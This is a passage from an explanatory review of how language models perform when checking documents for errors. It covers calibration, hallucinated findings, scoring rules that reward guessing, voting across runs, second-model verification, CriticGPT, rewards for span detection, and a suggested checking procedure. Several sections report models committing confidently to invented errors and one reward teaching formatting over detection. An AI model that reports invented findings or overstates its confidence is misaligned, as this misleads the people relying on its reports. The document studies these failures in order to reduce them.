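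| Accuracy when at least 90% confident | about 85% | 77% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 16 points | 18 points |

Sol did better than Luna on four of the five kinds of error. A much larger share of Sol's mistakes came with high confidence, but Sol made fewer mistakes overall, so the two models made about the same number of confident mistakes. Part of the difference in shares may also come from how the probabilities were collected, since Sol's were stated and Luna's were returned through a separate interface.

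More capable models were not always more confident. The other four decision models made only 10 to 30 percent of their mistakes at this level of confidence. One of them, from Perplexity, matched Sol's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faulty texts and its accuracy on sound ones) on claims that the source didn't support.

High confidence doesn't always produce invented errors either, because a checker can be confident that a text is sound. On ContraDoc, the collection of self-contradicting texts, Sol missed 31 percent of the faulty texts and flagged 13 percent of the clean ones. When it compared answers with their sources, it missed 6 percent of the faulty answers and flagged 29 percent of the sound ones. Most of Sol's mistakes came with high confidence, so it was probably confident in many of the "no error" verdicts it gave to self-contradicting texts.

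### Guessing is free when only hits count

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because the usual tests reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, silence earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the examiner chooses. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to score

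p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t turns the condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling pt leaves p > t.

When t is 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent sure. When t is 0, a wrong answer loses nothing, so a model should guess if it has any chance of being right. This is the earlier rule for reporting a doubtful finding, with the penalty for a miss set at 1 point.

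Scoring by recall alone sets t to 0. False findings then carry no penalty, so even a finding with a 1 percent chance of matching the answer key slightly raises the expected score. In the FLAWS test, GPT-5 found about twice as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Pro but named more than twice as many passages. If each wrong passage had subtracted just a twentieth of a point, GPT-5's average score would have been slightly below zero and Gemini's slightly above.

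The argument predicts that models will commit to answers more often if their developers train or select them with scores that give no credit for "I don't know". Such scores are common. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong. They later published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

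The evidence that these scores cause the guessing is indirect. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart of GPT-4's performance on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers, but matched it less closely afterwards. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also found the worst miscalibration in models that had gone through reinforcement learning. But that stage changes much else about a model. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without.

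The argument is also hard to apply to document checking because "no error" is the right answer to a clean document, while "I don't know" is never the right answer to a factual question. When half the test documents are clean, the scoring doesn't favour inventing an error, so an unsure model can guess either way. The argument predicts extra findings only when every test document is faulty, as in ScholScan, or when a habit of answering carries over from other tests. GPT-4 had the same kind of training and still reported very few of the contradictions in ContraDoc.

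The argument also doesn't depend on a model's ability. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, calls it a misconception that only larger models can avoid hallucination, and points out that models can abstain when they are uncertain. On this view, stronger models would guess more only if their developers had pushed them harder towards scores of this kind.

### More passages, more chances to be wrong

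A stronger checker may also examine more of the document. Suppose each sound passage it examines has a 2 percent chance of causing a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in n passages is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a checker has a 2 percent false-alarm rate per passage and its false alarms are independent, its chance of raising at least one is 18 percent over 10 passages and 80 percent over 80. This eightfold increase in passages is realistic because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro examined up to eight times as much evidence in ScholScan as the answer key required. The checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.25 percent per passage to keep the chance at 18 percent over 80 passages.

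The formula assumes that the passages are independent, meaning that a false alarm in one doesn't change the chance of a false alarm in another. In real documents, this is often untrue. If the checker misunderstands a definition, it may object to every passage that uses it. Suppose the 80 passages fall into 20 groups of four, and a misunderstanding causes false alarms in all four passages of a group or in none. The average number of false alarms is still 1.6, but the chance of at least one falls to 33 percent.

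The number of comparisons can grow much faster than the number of passages. A checker that looks for contradictions could compare each passage with every other, which takes 45 comparisons for 10 passages and 3,160 for 80.

This explanation is about how often a checker commits to a false finding. If it is right, false findings should increase with the amount of text examined, even if the checker is just as careful with each passage. SPOT offers some support. Its published precision and recall work out to roughly 3.5 unmatched findings per paper for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 2.3 for GPT-4.1 and 0.5 for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Scout is an exception, because it found almost none of the errors but made about 2.6 unmatched findings per paper.

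For 36 of the errors, Son and colleagues also gave five models only the page containing the error. Gemini's precision rose by 4.7 points and its recall by 13.5 points, and three of the other four models improved on both. The rise in precision fits the explanation, but precision would also rise if the models found more real errors and reported the same number of false ones.

Another result counts against the idea that wider search leads to more false findings. When He and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3, which should lead a model to examine more of a document, the number of unmatched findings fell by more than half. A model that reasons at length can also use the extra reasoning to test a suspicion before reporting it. Wider search raises the number of false findings only if the checker doesn't become more careful at the same time.

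### Only the hard cases are left

A stronger model's remaining failures may differ from a weaker model's because fewer of them are on easy documents. Hard documents often contain something else that looks wrong, and a model that misses the real error may report that instead. The made-up figures below assume that two models hallucinate at the same rates when they miss an error, in 20 percent of misses on easy documents and 70 percent of misses on hard ones.

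| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on easy documents | 400 | 50 |
| Hallucinations among them | 80 | 10 |
| Misses on hard documents | 200 | 150 |
| Hallucinations among them | 140 | 105 |
| Hallucinations as a share of all misses | 37% | 58% |

The strong model hallucinates about half as often as the weak one and is no more confident on any given kind of document, even though it seems more prone to hallucinate.

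Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that failures shift in this way. Some contradictions in ContraDoc were made by adding a sentence and others by replacing one. The replacements are harder to find, and they account for about 81 percent of the contradictions Luna missed and 91 percent of those Sol missed.

Models' stated confidence also seems to vary less than the difficulty of the questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave their answers an average confidence of 88 percent and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems and on detecting hallucinations, and underconfident on two easier sets of questions. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models showed this pattern, while smaller ones were overconfident throughout. If a model states about 90 percent confidence in nearly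 every answer, it will look badly overconfident on the answers it gets wrong, however few there are.

Comparisons of model sizes mostly agree with this. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that median stated confidence stayed between 80 and 100 percent at every size. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards that level. In *Know When You're Wrong*, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters was better calibrated than one with 4 billion, but its confidence was hardly any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, calibration improved with size in eight of 15 comparisons and worsened in seven.

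Selection of hard cases can raise the share of failures that are hallucinations. It can't raise the number of hallucinations if the stronger model fails only where the weaker one also failed, and in the same way. On the medical notes that Ahmed and colleagues used, GPT-5 flagged more than twice as many notes with no planted error as GPT-4.1 did, and selection can't explain those extra false alarms. It may still explain part of the rise in the share of failures that were hallucinations, and comparing the models only on notes that both got wrong would show how much.

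### Errors that recur in every run

Models give some wrong answers every time they are asked. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions and collected a standard answer plus 15 random samples for each question that a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, so the term describes agreement between answers rather than the probability a model states.

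In tests of nine models from two families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. So when a larger model was wrong, it was more likely to be wrong in the same way every time.

When a model makes a self-consistent error, meaning it gives the same wrong answer each time, a user can't expose the error by repeating the question, and the repetition may make it more believable. One common way to detect errors is to sample several answers, group them by meaning, and treat a wide spread as a warning. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, this method had an area under the ROC curve of 0.88 for inconsistent errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is chance. Three other kinds of detector also did worse on self-consistent errors, including one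 that used the model's internal state.

The cause is uncertain. Tan, Sun and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain widespread misconceptions, but the errors often differed between models. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. The overlap should have been larger if the questions were leading models to the same wrong answer.

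Some agreement is unrelated to the content of the answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28 percent of a set of hard science questions, whoever ran the test. But the questions were multiple-choice, and in a small sample, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent when the options were reordered. A document check has no lettered options, so agreement that comes from their order may not carry over.

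Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether selecting hard cases could explain recurring errors. Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, collected eight answers to each problem, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. For example, if six of the eight answers are wrong, and four of those are "12" and two are "15", the chance is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or 47 percent. The table gives the averages.

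| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons. Althoubi then kept only the problems on which the model had made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The effect remained in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems, and its median size fell only from 13.3 to 12.4 points. Little of the effect therefore comes from the model getting different problems wrong when it reasons.

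Size had no such effect. With reasoning off, the larger model's wrong answers were less alike than the smaller one's on all five benchmarks. With reasoning on, they were less alike on three and more alike on two. Reasoning also made errors rarer. On average, the share of problems where fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 percent.

A model may become more confident because it has already settled on an answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were more confident in an answer when it was their own than when the same answer came from a user. For some wrong answers, their confidence was near zero when the user gave the answer and up to 60 percent when the model did. If the same happens in document checking, a model that rates its confidence in its own findings in the same conversation will tend to rate it too high.

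It is less clear whether reasoning makes this worse. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde et al., 2025) found that models became more confident when they reasoned before answering, and that their confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. But *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings. These results may both be right, because the first study had the same models answer with and without reasoning, while the second compared models trained to reason with models that weren't.

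Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with one right answer. The closest case in error checking is from *MedPhysBench*, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept making the same mistake in its own calculations and rejected correct results because of it. To test the explanation on long documents, researchers would have to run a checker many times on the same error-free document and count how often each false finding recurred.

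### Real findings that look like overconfidence

Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the answer key. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a quiz whose scoring program marked "Hazell" wrong because the key had "James Hazell". Correcting such cases raised the measured accuracy of two models by 3 and 4 points and made them look considerably better calibrated.

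The distortion can be much larger in document checking, where answer keys are often incomplete, and it can be largest for the best checkers. Suppose a strong checker makes 100 findings and gives each a 90 percent chance of being right. Fifty match the key, 35 are real errors that the key doesn't list, and 15 are false. Scored against the key, the checker appears to be right 50 percent of the time and overconfident by 40 points, but it is actually right 85 percent of the time and overconfident by 5. A weak checker makes 30 findings with the same stated confidence, of which 20 match the key, 5 are real but unlisted, and 5 are false. It appears overconfident by 23 points but is actually overconfident by 7. The strong checker therefore looks far more overconfident than the weak one, although it is slightly less overconfident.

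The effect of errors missing from the answer key depends on the checker and the documents. Experts who reviewed o3's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's findings on a few SPOT papers confirmed only one real error outside the key, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres, though they may have overlooked others. Gemini also reported that a paper described a change from 0.116 to 1.03 as a decrease. That would be a real error if Gemini quoted the paper correctly, but the published review doesn't discuss it. On FIND, many of GPT-5's findings that weren't in the answer key were real errors, and a calibration test that relied on the key would have counted them as overconfident mistakes.

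## What reduces one failure without raising the other?

Making a checker more or less likely to report errors only moves its reporting threshold, so missed errors usually fall as invented errors rise, or the reverse. A real improvement reduces at least one failure without raising the other. Few studies have measured both failures, so the evidence for many popular remedies covers only one of them.

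### Searching the document for each quotation

One simple defence against invented findings is to make the checker quote word for word the passage it objects to, and have a program search the document for the quotation. *When Auditors Fabricate* recommends this for every finding, though it did not test the method. A text search would have rejected all the phrases that Gemini invented in that study, such as "telepathic squirrel", but it would not have found any of the 140 planted errors that the model missed in the large batches.

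The search should accept near matches, because line breaks and hyphens often differ between a PDF and the text that a model quotes. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes software that does this for a similar purpose. When a first check suggests that a cited paper may not support a claim, a language model picks out the most relevant sentence, and the software matches that sentence to the paper's text before requesting a second verdict. A search that is too strict will reject real findings, so it is safer to send a finding that fails the search back to the checker than to delete it.

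A text search for the quoted words can't catch a misreading. A checker that wrongly proposes changing the school district's 2021–2022 total from 5,103 to 5,113 can still quote the printed total accurately. Asking the checker to quote both sides of a contradiction, in this case the five entries and the total, helps because the reader can then test the claim. For missing content, the checker can quote only the place where the content should be.

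In *RLSeek*, Huang, Wen and colleagues studied models trained to find unsupported statements in AI-written answers. Wrong verdicts were strongly associated with reasoning that did not refer explicitly to evidence in the source. This is a reason to ask for quotations, but it doesn't prove that quoting would have corrected the verdicts, because a model that has misunderstood a text may also be less able to cite it.

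### Leaving sums and references to ordinary programs

A few lines of code can add up the enrolment table. This finds the wrong total for 2019–2020 and disproves the claim about 2021–2022, so it reduces both missed and invented errors. It could help most with long financial tables, because GPT-5 rarely caught the natural errors in financial reports, and most of those were wrong sums.

Someone still has to tell the program which cells should add up. A language model can do this, but it may choose the wrong cells. The program also has to allow for rounding, since five percentages rounded to whole numbers can properly add up to anything from 98 to 102.

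Code can also check p-values, because a program can recompute them from other figures that a paper normally reports. Samsonau cites an older program, statcheck, that found inconsistent p-values in about half of the psychology papers it examined.

Samsonau's software, sciwrite-lint, checks scientific manuscripts on the author's computer. It uses a small language model to check totals and percentages, and fixed rules to check citations and cross-references. One rule flags citations with no entry in the bibliography, and another flags references to figures or sections that don't exist. Samsonau planted 68 such faults in 30 papers, and the rules found 67 of them with no false positives.

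The software's full output was much less reliable. The software made 1,755 findings on the 27 papers it processed completely, or 65 per paper. A Claude model judged 379 of them, taken from the top 20 for each paper, and classed 60 percent as false, 14 percent as true and 26 percent as uncertain.

Most of the false findings came from database searches, so the contrast is not simply between rules and language models. When a reference had no identifier such as a DOI, the software searched for its title and often missed papers that exist or matched the wrong one. Samsonau later replaced this with a method that also compares authors, years and journals. The 60 percent figure dates from before that change.

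Fixed rules are dependable when they test something exact, but this limits what they can find. For example, a rule can catch a reference to Figure 9 in a paper with eight figures, but not a reference to Figure 3 that should have been to Figure 4.

### Smaller portions, separate passes and reasoning

The usual advice for reducing omissions is to give the checker less to read at a time. *When Auditors Fabricate* recommends small batches, with the text placed directly in the prompt instead of behind links. Both are sensible precautions, but the study didn't test either one separately.

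Son and colleagues' SPOT benchmark provides better evidence. Four of five models improved on both precision and recall when they saw only the page with the error. But a reader who doesn't know where the error is has to submit every page, so false alarms could still add up.

A checker should look for missing content in a separate pass, because Park and colleagues found that asking about it can make the checker miss other errors. Fox and colleagues' checkers did much better on clinical notes when they first listed the facts to look for.

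For a research paper, the list could come from a reporting checklist. The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (a plan that researchers file before a study) and the statement that the paper reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. No system flagged their absence. A checklist with those items would prompt a system to look for them, though Litvak reports no test of one.

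Letting the model reason before it answers is one of the few changes with good evidence that it reduces both failures. In He and colleagues' test of Qwen3, reasoning raised recall and more than halved the number of unmatched findings. Litvak's results for two OpenAI models are less conclusive but suggest the same effect.

| Model | Planted errors caught (of 100) | Findings on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
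| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 |

Reasoning reduced the number of findings by 27 percent for GPT-5.5 and 34 percent for GPT-5.4, while the differences in errors caught were too small to mean much. However, Litvak did not check whether the findings that disappeared were false.

### Running the same checker again

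Suppose a checker has a 0.6 chance of finding each real error in any run. If two runs are independent, accepting findings from either run gives a recall of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, while accepting only findings that appear in both gives 0.6² = 0.36.

The number of false findings changes in the same direction. Suppose the documents also have 100 sound passages that look suspicious, and the checker has a 0.2 chance of objecting to each one. The chance that at least one of two runs objects is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and the chance that both do is 0.2² = 0.04.

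| Rule | Real errors reported | False findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Either of two runs | 84 | 36 | 70% |
| Both of two runs | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| At least two of three runs | 65 | 10 | 86% |

When a document is checked twice, accepting findings from either run reduces missed errors but adds false findings, and requiring both runs to agree does the opposite. Taking the majority of three runs reduces both compared with a single run, because a majority vote makes a finding more likely to be reported if it appears in more than half of runs and less likely if it appears in fewer. Errors that most runs miss therefore become even harder to catch. If a checker finds an error in 40 percent of runs, the majority of three will find it only 35 percent of the time.

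Real runs are not independent. A recall of 0.6 could also mean that the checker finds the same 60 of 100 errors on every run, in which case every rule in the table would yield those 60. False findings can also recur across runs, and a vote will then keep them.

Tests of repeated runs and voting have had mixed results. Litvak ran models three times on the same papers and found no additional errors. On SPOT, repeated runs of o3 did find more errors, though fewer than they would have if the runs had been independent. In Tan and colleagues' test on self-contradicting texts, majority voting reduced both missed and invented errors for GPT-4o but made both worse for Llama 3.2, slightly in some cases and clearly in others.

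### What agreement between checkers is worth

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, November 2026) measured how much more reliable a finding is when several versions of a checker agree on it. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, then split each answer into single claims and compared each claim with five passages from the European guidelines.

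The system's four versions differed in how they divided the guidelines into passages and which parts they searched. Each version ran three times. The researchers checked all 606 flags by hand. The flags concerned 160 different claims, and a practising physician confirmed that 59 of these claims were real errors.

Claims flagged by all four versions were real errors 56.4 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for claims flagged by only one. The next table uses the published counts to show how the results would change if more versions had to agree.

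| Versions that must agree | Claims reported | Real errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 160 | 59 | 37% | 100% |
| At least two | 110 | 46 | 42% | 78% |
| At least three | 75 | 38 | 51% | 64% |
| All four | 55 | 31 | 56% | 53% |

Recall here covers only errors that at least one version flagged, so the first row is 100 percent by definition. Requiring all four versions to agree removes 77 of the 101 false reports but also loses 28 of the 59 real errors. Agreement is therefore more useful for ranking findings than for deleting them. Even unanimous agreement is far from proof that an error is real, since 44 percent of the unanimous reports were wrong. All four versions used the same model to read the passages, so they probably shared many of its misreadings.

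Repeated runs seem to have helped much more here than in Litvak's test. One run of a given version caught 36 to 41 percent of the 59 errors, and three runs together caught 71 to 80 percent. But each run appears to have started with a new answer from GPT-5.4. An error that one run didn't report may not have been in that run's answer, so checking the same finished document several times should help less.

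Better evidence improved both results. The version that searched only the relevant section of the right guideline made 78 correct flags and 76 false ones. The version with the largest passages and no restriction on where it searched made 63 correct flags and 78 false ones. Retrieval worked poorly on ScholScan, where the questions rarely named the error's subject, but here each claim named what to look for. Restricting the search required knowing which section each question came from.

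### A second model to test each finding

Masimov and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge all 606 flags, using the same guideline passages. They did not test a system that required both models to agree, but its results can be calculated from their counts.

| | First model alone | Both models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 284 | 234 |
| False flags | 322 | 149 |
| Precision | 47% | 61% |

The second model would have removed 54 percent of the false flags and 18 percent of the correct ones. This is a better trade-off than requiring all four versions to agree. The second model might have missed some errors because it had also written the answers.

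A second model can also help find errors that the first model missed. The physician reviewed 100 claims that the first model had accepted, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 claims that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people should first check claims on which two models disagree.

The second model needs access to the evidence. Tan and colleagues' redact-and-retry filter was given only the quoted sentences, which may be why it did not improve discrimination. Bianchi and colleagues measured precision only on the findings their filter kept, so the filter's effect is unknown.

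### Reviewers that read in several steps

Some systems put a language model through a longer procedure instead of giving it one prompt. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (June 2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues compared three of these systems with a single prompt that asks for all the problems in a paper. They planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics, and tested the strongest models on 24 of them.

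OpenAIReview, a system from a University of Chicago lab, splits a paper into passages and gives them to the model one at a time, along with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. Finally, it merges duplicate comments. Another system, coarse, has several agents review different sections at the same time and then edits their comments into a shorter list.

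The table shows the share of planted errors that each combination found.

| Model | Single prompt | OpenAIReview | 'coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.4% | 52.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 31.4% | 45.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% | 12.3% |

OpenAIReview raised recall with every model, but extra steps don't always help. With all four models that ran it, 'coarse found fewer errors than the single prompt. The third system, a commercial service called Reviewer3, found 26.5 percent of the errors. Nguyen and colleagues think 'coarse and Reviewer3 did poorly because they report only the five to ten most important problems per paper.

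With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview raised recall most for faulty experiments, from 67 to 85 percent, and for false claims, from 67 to 83 percent. For small changes to equations, recall rose only from 46 to 47 percent. This pattern fits the design, because a running summary should help most when the evidence is in another part of the paper.

Nguyen and colleagues did not measure precision, so OpenAIReview may have found more errors partly by making more comments. They report an average of 19 comments per paper for OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 and 3.7 for the single prompt with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Because the models differ, these figures don't show how many comments the extra steps added.

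The only evidence on false findings comes from a public website that runs OpenAIReview with Claude Opus 4.6. Users voted on 690 of 27,587 comments and disliked 283. A language model classed 109 of the disliked comments (38.5 percent) as false positives, and most of the others as nitpicks, unreasonable requests or correct points that the author had dismissed. The overall share of false comments is unknown because users voted on so few.

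Combining different models reduced missed errors further. Six models using OpenAIReview together found 83.3 percent of the errors, compared with 71.6 percent for GPT-5.5 alone. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100 errors, and the best single model caught 71. But the nine model runs that Litvak lists produced 3,211 findings on ten papers, about 320 per paper, counting duplicates. Neither study shows how many of the additional findings were false.

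### CriticGPT and the length of a critique

Training can also change how well a model finds errors. An early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in the code and then rate critiques of it. A reward model learned to predict the ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

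Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and nitpicks. To control this, the team had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

score = reward + m × number of highlighted passages

The user sets the value of m. Suppose a short critique has a reward of 2.0 and highlights three passages, while a long one has a reward of 1.4 and highlights six. When m is 0.1, the short critique scores higher, 2.3 to 2.0. When m is 0.3, the long one scores higher, 3.2 to 2.9. The user can therefore choose how thorough the critic should be without retraining it, but a more thorough critic still produces more false findings.

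Two other results improved on this trade-off. Without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, on bugs that people had already found in ChatGPT's answers. Programmers who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did and reported fewer invented ones, which was better than the model could do alone at any setting of m. The programs were short, though, so the benefit may differ for long documents.

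### Rewards that punish false findings

More recent work includes false findings directly in the reward. Su, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, trained a model to compare AI-written text with its source and mark the passages that the source did not support. The reward r for each reply was

r = 1 if the text has no unsupported passages and the model marks none

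r = F1 otherwise

Su and colleagues calculated F1 by counting characters in the marked passages. A model scores 0 if it marks an error in a text that has none, or marks nothing in a text that has errors.

This reward favours silence. Suppose the model thinks a text has a probability q of being faulty, and its marks would earn an average F1 of f if it is. Marking passages has an expected reward of q × f, and silence has an expected reward of 1 − q. Marking is therefore better only when

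q > 1 / (1 + f)

If f is 0.4, the model should mark passages only when it is more than 71 percent sure that the text is faulty. The threshold is high because the model gets full credit for marking nothing in a sound text, but little credit for correctly judging a text faulty unless it marks the right words. In training, precision stayed fairly high while recall gradually fell.

Reducing the reward for correctly marking nothing would not solve this, because the training method rescales the rewards within each group of replies to the same text. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If three replies to a sound text mark nothing and one raises a false alarm, rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 become 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, and so would rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Su and colleagues instead halved the rescaled values for sound texts, which gave those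 texts less influence on training.

*SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a similar reward and added a larger model as a tutor. When the smaller model's reply scored badly, the tutor often analysed the reasoning and asked a guiding question without giving away the answer, and the smaller model tried again. The tutor took part only in training.

The two teams used different starting models, so the figures below are comparable within each study but not between them.

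| Training method | Su: precision | Su: recall | Dong: precision | Dong: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from worked examples | 54.1 | 47.0 | 57.5 | 59.9 |
| Plain reward | 64.9 | 47.3 | 66.4 | 55.1 |
| Half weight for sound texts | 62.9 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 58.7 |
| Reward with a tutor | – | – | 67.3 | 59.8 |

With the tutor, Dong and colleagues' model was almost ten points more precise than it was after learning from examples, and it lost almost no recall. Su and colleagues' adjusted reward improved both precision and recall compared with learning from examples. In Su and colleagues' test, GPT-5 had a recall of 71.2 and a precision of 30.0 without any special training. Marking a whole sentence when only two words are wrong also lowers precision, so this score doesn't mean that 70 percent of GPT-5's findings were false.

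Part of the trade-off returns when the model judges whether a text contains any unsupported passage. Dong and colleagues' model caught 86 percent of faulty texts after learning from examples and 82 percent after training with the tutor. False alarms fell from about 17 to 11 for every 100 faulty texts, based on the published precision and recall. The tutor therefore helped most clearly with marking the right words. Dong and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

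A poorly designed reward can teach a model to format its output correctly rather than to detect errors. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) describes an X-ray report checker trained with a reward that treated every badly formatted record as wrong. The share of invalid records fell from 8.4 to 0.4 percent, but the "false-strike rate", a measure of false alarms, stayed between 43.7 and 47.5 percent.

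Neither Su's nor Dong's reward depends on how confident the model says it is. TruthRL, a method for question answering, comes closer. According to *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026), its reward distinguishes correct answers, hallucinations and expressions of uncertainty, which substantially reduced hallucinations. A document checker could similarly have the option of reporting a possible error for someone to look at.

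### A procedure for checking a document

The evidence for these steps comes from separate studies, and none of them tested the whole procedure.

1. Put the full text in the prompt, after making sure that equations and tables have survived conversion. Some documents in FIND reached the models incomplete, and Bianchi and colleagues' checker objected to a formula that had lost its square root in conversion.
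2. Use ordinary programs to add up tables and look for citations and cross-references that lead nowhere. Samsonau's rules found 67 of 68 such reference faults without a false alarm.
3. Have a reasoning model read one passage at a time with a running summary, as in Nguyen and colleagues' best system. Define the kinds of error to look for, which raised detection without adding false alarms in Park and colleagues' test. Don't say how many errors to expect, because some models will report that number whether or not it is right.
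4. Look for missing content separately, using a list of what the document should contain. Even with such a list, Fox and colleagues' checkers missed most of the missing facts, so a person should also go through the most important items.
5. Ask for an exact quotation with every finding, including both sides of any contradiction, and search the document for it. Return findings that fail the search to the checker.
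6. If a missed error would be costly, add a different model before running the same one again. Combining models caught 20 more of Litvak's 100 errors than the best single model, while repeated runs of one model added none. Allow time for a much longer list of findings.
7. Give each finding and the relevant passages to a second model, and read the findings it supports first. In Masimov and colleagues' data, 61 percent of the flags that the second model supported were correct, compared with 22 percent of the others. Those others still included 50 correct flags, so delete them only if reading them would cost more than missing an error.
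8. Let someone who knows the subject judge the findings and make any corrections. McAleese and colleagues found that people who edited a model's critique reported fewer invented bugs than the model did alone. Automatic correction is risky: it introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in Masimov and colleagues' final answers.
9. From time to time, include a document with a known error and a clean one of the same kind, and record omissions and false alarms separately. False-alarm rates varied so widely in *MedPhysBench* that one model's record says little about another's.
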